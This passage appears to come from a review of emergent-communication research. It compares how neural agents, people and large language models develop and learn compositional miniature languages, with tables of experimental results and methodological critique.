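They tested the mechanisms on images of coloured shapes (Shapes3D) and of a robot arm (MPI3D), with ten runs per version. Lower reconstruction error is better:

| Training | Shapes: similarity | Shapes: error | Robot arm: similarity | Robot arm: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generations | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.133 | 0.015 |
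| Progressive decoding, no generations | 0.270 | 0.238 | 0.137 | 0.015 |
| Imitating messages | 0.257 | 0.200 | 0.135 | 0.016 |
| Final-state imitation | 0.283 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.020 |
| All three mechanisms | 0.292 | 0.194 | 0.153 | 0.020 |

Ordinary imitation of messages hardly increased similarity on either dataset, so replacing speakers was not enough alone. Final-state imitation helped more, perhaps because speakers that are free to choose their own messages can pick ones that are easier for them to produce. Progressive decoding increased similarity on the shapes dataset without any newcomers, so structure can also come from requiring each symbol to be informative.

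On the robot-arm images, final-state imitation made the languages more structured but the reconstructions worse. The comparison doesn't include a version with the first two mechanisms but not the third, so the third mechanism's own contribution is unclear. The new speaker learns with the old listener, whose weights stay fixed, so messages during imitation only need to suit a listener that already knows the language. The measures in the table don't show how quickly a new listener would learn the language.

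### Larger populations instead of resets

People who talk to many partners keep meeting listeners who don't know their habits, and Raviv and colleagues attributed the structure in their experiments to this. Populations of neural agents could create the same pressure without replacing any agents. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent Communication at Scale* with 1, 10 and 50 pairs of agents, reshuffling the pairs at every training step. The agents communicated about photographs of faces (CelebA) or of many kinds of objects (ImageNet), and the listener chose among 1,024 candidates.

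Larger populations had no consistent advantage. Accuracy on unseen faces was 89.0% with one pair, 91.1% with ten and 90.7% with fifty. On the other photographs it fell slightly, from 96.1% to 95.8% and 95.3%. Training ten separate pairs and keeping the best gave 90.7% on unseen faces and 97.6% on the other photographs, so a large population had little advantage over choosing the best of several separate pairs.

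Populations were more useful when speakers imitated one another. At regular intervals, the most successful of a few randomly chosen speakers taught the others. With fifty pairs, accuracy rose to 92.8% on faces and 96.7% on the other photographs. New listeners also learned to pick out images from these speakers' messages more successfully, but did not consistently learn to classify the images better. The improvement could come from copying effective speakers rather than from selecting easily learned languages, because teachers were chosen for their success.

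To measure how easily a language can be learned, Chaabouni and colleagues froze the speakers and trained new listeners on their messages in a different task. In experiments with faces, this measure correlated with accuracy on unseen images at over 0.90, while topographic similarity did not correlate significantly. But the languages came from games with between 16 and 1,024 candidates, so they also differed in expressivity, and a listener can't recover details that a message leaves out, however easy the language is to learn. In a harder referential game, new listeners reached 56.3% with languages from 16-candidate games and 83.6% with languages from 1,024-candidate games.

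*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* likewise found no consistent benefit from adding more agents. Galke and colleagues report that larger populations did develop more structured languages when the agents had different learning rates. Agents in ordinary simulations are practically identical, which may be why adding more of them has so little effect.

A population may also need diversity among both speakers and listeners. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), networks communicated with sketches instead of strings of symbols. As groups grew, the sketches from separately trained groups became more alike and depended less on the habits of particular partners. Exposing only the speakers or only the listeners to a varied population did not fully prevent agents from adapting to one another. This fits Li and Bowling's weak results with one speaker and ten staggered listeners,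 though sketches, unlike symbols, can resemble what they represent.

Toquebiau and colleagues found that agents agreed on symbols more often when each agent both spoke and listened. In their population of ten, every agent did both, using the same internal representations, and as a listener also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. On photographs of faces, two agents describing the same image chose the same symbol 83% of the time. Without the imitation training, this fell to 68%. When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, the figure was 14% without imitation training and 19% with it.

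In the divided population, listeners learned each speaker's separate vocabulary. The population needed about 20 million interactions to reach 95% success, compared with half a million when all agents both spoke and listened. The extra difficulty for listeners didn't lead the speakers to a common language, so a language can be much harder for listeners to learn without this changing how speakers use it.

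Toquebiau and colleagues then added a new listener to populations of 100 agents that communicated about colours. The listener needed about 10,000 interactions to learn languages formed without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 to learn those formed with the strongest imitation. Imitation increased agreement and also reduced the number of symbols in regular use, so newcomers had fewer to learn. In populations of ten, 95% of messages about colours used about 9 symbols with imitation and 20 without it. Success in the original game was slightly lower with imitation. The newcomers arrived only after the languages had formed, so the pressure to teach them can't have caused the agreement.

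## People, small networks and large language models compared

To find out whether people and networks benefit from structure in the same way, researchers have to teach both the same languages. In *What makes a language easy to learn?*, Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer (2021) taught people ten miniature languages. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) then taught the same languages to small networks and to a large language model, which is a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing to continue text.

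### Ten languages for a hundred adults

In 2021, Raviv and colleagues chose ten languages from group experiments by Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, in which participants had invented labels for 23 scenes of moving shapes. The languages ranged from almost unstructured to highly regular, and all had fairly short words.

They ranked the languages by a structure score, a form of topographic similarity. The difference between two scenes is the angle between their directions divided by 180 degrees, plus 1 if the scenes show different shapes. The difference between two labels is their edit distance divided by the length of the longer label.

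In one fairly regular language, for example, muif-a stands for a shape moving at 45 degrees and muif-e for the same shape moving at 135 degrees. These scenes differ by 90/180 = 0.5 and their labels by 1/6 = 0.17. The label fak-e stands for a different shape moving at 120 degrees. It differs from muif-a by 1 + 75/180 = 1.42 in meaning and by 5/6 = 0.83 in form. The scores of the ten languages range from 0.07 to 0.85.

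A hundred Dutch-speaking adults took part, ten for each language. They watched scenes with their labels, picked the scene that matched a label from four or eight candidates, and typed labels for scenes. After encountering every label nine times, they typed labels for the 23 scenes in a memory test and for 13 new combinations of shape and direction in a generalisation test.

Raviv and colleagues had predicted that people would reproduce more labels exactly if the language had more structure. This was only partly right, because people did best with highly structured languages but worst with partly structured ones. The fitted curve was lowest at a structure score of 0.36. During data collection, the researchers noticed that many errors involved a single letter, so they also used a measure that gives credit for nearly correct labels. By that measure, the low point was at 0.18, and the advantage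 of more structure grew steeply towards the regular end.

Unlike the other six, the four languages with scores between 0.25 and 0.59 also used some labels for more than one scene. This ambiguity should have made them easier to memorise, so it can't explain why people did badly with them. More likely, people struggled because these languages contain patterns with many exceptions. Their poor results are a problem for the idea that languages become compositional gradually, because a language changing from holistic to compositional has to pass through a range where people gain little or nothing from the extra structure.

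Other studies of people also disagree. *Systematic languages are easier to learn* reports that errors decreased on average as languages became more systematic, using data collected in 2011 from 80 English-speaking adults. But Raviv and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Berdicevskis, in which languages in a chain became more compositional without people learning them any more accurately.

The results for new scenes were clearer. People who had learned more structured languages followed their patterns more closely when labelling new scenes, and their labels for the same scene were more alike. Some people who had learned a highly structured language didn't notice that the scenes were new.

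### The same languages for networks

Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks, 100 on each language, all from random starting weights. Each network read and wrote labels letter by letter, with separate components for reading and writing that used the same internal representation of the scene. Training lasted 100 rounds, each with the same three activities that people had gone through.

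The language model was GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022 and is now several generations old. Galke and colleagues used it without training it. They put all 23 labelled scenes into its prompt (the text it receives), added one more scene without a label, and let the model complete the line.

| Learner | Encounters with each label | Labels not reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 33.30% |
| Recurrent networks | about 300, if each activity covered the language once per round | 13.87% |
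| GPT-3.5 | 1, still in the prompt during the test | 7.39% |

These error rates aren't directly comparable, because people had to remember the labels, while GPT-3.5 only had to copy them from a few lines above. Galke and colleagues found that all three kinds of learner made mistakes that were closer to the correct label when the language had more structure. For GPT-3.5, however, this result is based on only 17 wrong labels out of 230 (an error rate of 7.39%).

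All three also extended structured languages to new scenes more systematically than unstructured ones. For one new scene in an unstructured language, a person typed kokoke, a recurrent network produced seefe and GPT-3.5 produced tik-tik. For a new scene in one of the more structured languages, all three produced fas-a.

The generalisation score behind this result correlates differences in meaning with differences in form, comparing a learner's labels for new scenes with its labels for familiar ones. An unstructured language has no pattern to extend, so even a perfect learner would score low. Raviv and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling each person's score relative to the best score for that language. Galke and colleagues define the score as the plain correlation, so it reflects the language as well as the learner. Growing agreement between learners is better evidence, because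 it shows they found the same pattern.

The advantage of structure for memorising faded as training went on. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the figures for four points in training. Similarity to the correct label runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how much it rose with each increase of one standard deviation (0.28) in structure score.

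| Training round | Average similarity to the correct label | Gain from more structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.459 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 0.830 | 0.094 |
| 70 | 0.936 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.965 | 0.005 |

The networks could therefore memorise even the unstructured languages almost completely, as the same three researchers had suspected in 2022 when they pointed to networks' spare capacity. That capacity removed the difference in final memory between structured and unstructured languages, but networks still learned structured languages faster, and the advantage of structure for new scenes grew during training.

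The number of networks makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand networks give a precise estimate of how well networks learn these ten languages, but there are only two languages at each level of structure. The statistical analysis allows for random variation between networks and between scenes, but not between languages. Two languages that differ in structure also differ in their words, so some of the effect could come from properties other than structure. Experiments that shuffle the labels of a single language avoid this problem.

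### How much of this concerns listeners

In both final tests, people and networks produced labels, which is the speaker's task. The evidence about people as listeners comes from the training phase, when they picked scenes to match labels. Their choices were closer to the correct scene in more structured languages. Their typed labels also improved significantly faster from block to block with those languages, but their scene choices did not. The comparison between blocks is rough, because the last block had eight candidate scenes instead of four. The same people also practised typing labels, and someone who has learned to build muif-a from its parts can use that knowledge to interpret it.

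The recurrent networks were also trained to guess which of several candidate scenes a label described. The reading component turns a label into a list of numbers, and training moves this list closer to the list for the matching scene and away from the lists for the other candidates. Galke and colleagues plot how often the networks picked the right scene during training, but their statistical analyses cover only the labels that the networks wrote. GPT-3.5 only wrote labels. None of the learners had to interpret a label for a scene it had never seen, so the experiments don't measure a listener's accuracy on unseen meanings.

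The networks also received the scenes in a form that suited the regular languages. Each scene consisted of six numbers, four for the shape and two for the sine and cosine of the angle. Galke and colleagues chose the format they considered easiest for a network. In one of the most regular languages, the ending -t stands for 90 degrees, -a for 180 degrees and -aat for 150 degrees, which lies between the two but closer to 180. The sine and cosine change similarly as the direction turns from 90 to 180 degrees. Shape and direction were thus separate in both the input and the labels, as in the earlier experiments where listeners learned compositional languages fastest.

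People invented all ten languages, so any regularities in them came from people. None was designed to follow a rule that networks can use but people overlook, like the rules Perkins tested. The adults and GPT-3.5 had also already learned human languages. The recurrent networks had not, so they are the best evidence here that the advantage doesn't depend on knowing another language.

### Measurement and missing pressures

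Galke and Raviv use these findings to argue that people and networks are less different than early work on emergent languages suggested. They attribute the missing link between compositional structure and success with new meanings largely to the topographic similarity measure, and other differences to pressures that affect people but are absent from standard network training.

Human languages tend to have short words for frequent meanings, but networks used messages as long as the game allowed. Speaker networks faced no penalty for long messages, which help the listener because they can differ from each other in more places. When Rita and colleagues penalised long messages in 2020 and trained listeners to work out the meaning as early as possible, speakers gave frequent meanings shorter messages.

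The argument about measurement is less convincing, because the structure score is itself a form of topographic similarity and it predicted generalisation well in all three kinds of learner. An important difference is that Galke and colleagues taught finished languages to newcomers, while the earlier studies that found no link tested the networks that had invented the languages. Chaabouni and colleagues had already shown this contrast between original pairs and new listeners in their 2020 experiments.

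Some listeners did better with languages other than the compositional one, including listeners that received unordered sets (Guo and colleagues) or had to output sums and differences (Kharitonov and Baroni). Measurement can't explain these results, because in both cases the experimenters had written the compositional language themselves and didn't need a measure to identify it. Missing pressures can't explain them either, because the listeners learned finished languages from a list, with no partner to adapt to. Adding a pressure to communicate or to teach newcomers would affect which languages survive, but not which one such a listener learns more easily.

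Galke and Raviv include the advantage of structure among the biases that all learning systems seem to have without being specially designed for them. The exceptions show that this claim is too general, at least for listeners.

### What a prompt changes

A large language model can learn a miniature language from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. This involves no training steps, so learning speed can't be measured the way it is for other networks.

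Sample complexity does apply to large language models, and it is easy to measure in principle. An experimenter could add examples to the prompt one at a time until the model reached a chosen accuracy, first with a compositional language and then with a shuffled version. But the result would depend on the preferences the model had acquired from human text, which act as its prior. If the model needed few examples, the language might just resemble something in that text. Galke and colleagues always gave GPT-3.5 all 23 examples, so their experiment doesn't show how many it needed.

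The transmission bottleneck also changes. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which Galke and Raviv compare to working memory. The comparison is useful because researchers control exactly what the window contains. In these experiments, however, a list of 15 labels took up only a small fraction of the window of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta that can process about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A bottleneck therefore exists only if the experimenter leaves examples out. Even then, the model can look up every example it was given, whereas a person would forget some of them.

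A model may fail to reproduce an answer even when it can look it up. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a list of invented labels and asked it to label a picture that was on the list. It wrote the correct label 45.3% of the time, but chose the correct one from several options 97.3% of the time. The error rate in such a test therefore depends as much on how the experimenter asks as on how hard the language is.

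### Language models as players

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then had pairs of these models play a referential game. The 27 pictures were described in words by shape, colour and number, with three values for each attribute. The models started with random labels for 15 of them. During the game, the speaker's prompt contained the list of labelled pictures without the current one, so the speaker had to work out a label from the others. The listener chose from four candidates. The program inserted each candidate into the listener's prompt and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability. New labels replaced old ones in the lists, so the language could change without any change to the models.

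The pairs succeeded in about 70% of interactions in the first round and about 75% later, compared with 25% for guessing. The labels became more structured over the four rounds. The more structured a language was, the more consistently the models labelled new pictures, with a correlation of 0.735. The labels also became longer, as they do with networks under no pressure to be brief.

The most structured language lost some colour distinctions. Its labels mostly end in su for one object, pepi for two and pitite for three, and begin with a part for the shape. But ginupepi describes two objects of the second shape whether they are blue, orange or green. A listener rarely needs the colour in this game. Choosing among four random candidates from all 27 pictures, a listener would be right about 89% of the time with a language that marks only shape and number. Across all simulations, only 62% of the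 labels in the final test were distinct.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also ran six chains of eight generations, in which new models learned part of the previous generation's language. After a single generation, models reproduced the labels much more accurately. But the share of distinct labels fell from 71% to 52% over the chain, and communication didn't improve. Structure didn't increase significantly, even though the experimenters always passed on the more structured of the two players' languages. Chains of people who only had to learn a language lost distinctions in a similar way. The models lost them even though they also communicated, which suggests that the game put too little pressure on them to be precise.

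*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) adds 15 pairs of people and 15 mixed pairs of a person and a model, all playing the same game. Pairs of people succeeded in 52% of interactions in the first round and 80% in the last. Mixed pairs reached 66%. A larger share of labels were distinct in people's languages than in the models' (84% against 62%), and people's labels were shorter. Mixed pairs' languages were closer to people's in both respects. The paper concludes that the models were the more flexible partners. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs believed they had played with another person.

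In all three kinds of pair, communication was more successful when the language was more structured. This is a correlation, and the same players both wrote and interpreted the labels, so it can't show whether structure helped them as listeners.

### Frozen models with different memories

Results with a newer model are broadly similar. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini invent a code from scratch, in fixed roles as speaker and listener. The eight objects varied in colour, shape and size, with two values for each, and the listener chose among four candidates. The models' weights stayed fixed, so anything they learned had to be in their prompts.

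Every prompt contained the last 20 rounds. Some pairs had nothing else, while others also had some kind of lasting record. The following averages are for the last 50 of 200 rounds, with 27 possible messages and three runs per design:

| Memory in addition to the last 20 rounds | Success | Topographic similarity | Objects that share their usual message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared table of successful messages | 83% | 0.00 | 25% |
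| None | 66% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Private list of ten entries | 53% | 0.18 | 63% |
| Private list and a general note | 46% | 0.12 | 46% |

The design of the memory affected how well the models coordinated, but better coordination did not mean more compositional codes. With 25 possible messages, pairs with a notebook succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 75% for pairs without one, but their average similarity was only 0.10, compared with 0.38. Talebirad and colleagues report that both players usually ended up with a list of whole messages. They caution that their results are only indicative, because they ran most settings only once and the others three to eight times.

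Pairs failed most often when there were exactly eight messages, one per object, although the researchers had thought compositional codes might be most likely in this condition. Average success was 54% both with and without a notebook. If two objects received the same message early on, the players rarely agreed on the unused message, so the mistake tended to persist.

A limit on the number of messages differs from a transmission bottleneck, which was practically absent here. Any given object had a 93% chance of appearing in the last 20 rounds, so the players seldom had to name or recognise an object without a recent example. The instructions also required the speaker to give different objects different codes, but the game did not reward it for building those codes from parts.

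One pair with 25 possible messages shows that a listener may have little need to interpret the parts of a message. In its notebook, the speaker assigned A to red, C to blue, D to circle and E to square. It combined colour with shape and added B for small only when necessary. The listener instead kept a list of complete messages, much like Freeborn's simplest listeners, and still found the right object 88% of the time. Two colours and two shapes make only four combinations, so it could manage with a very short list.
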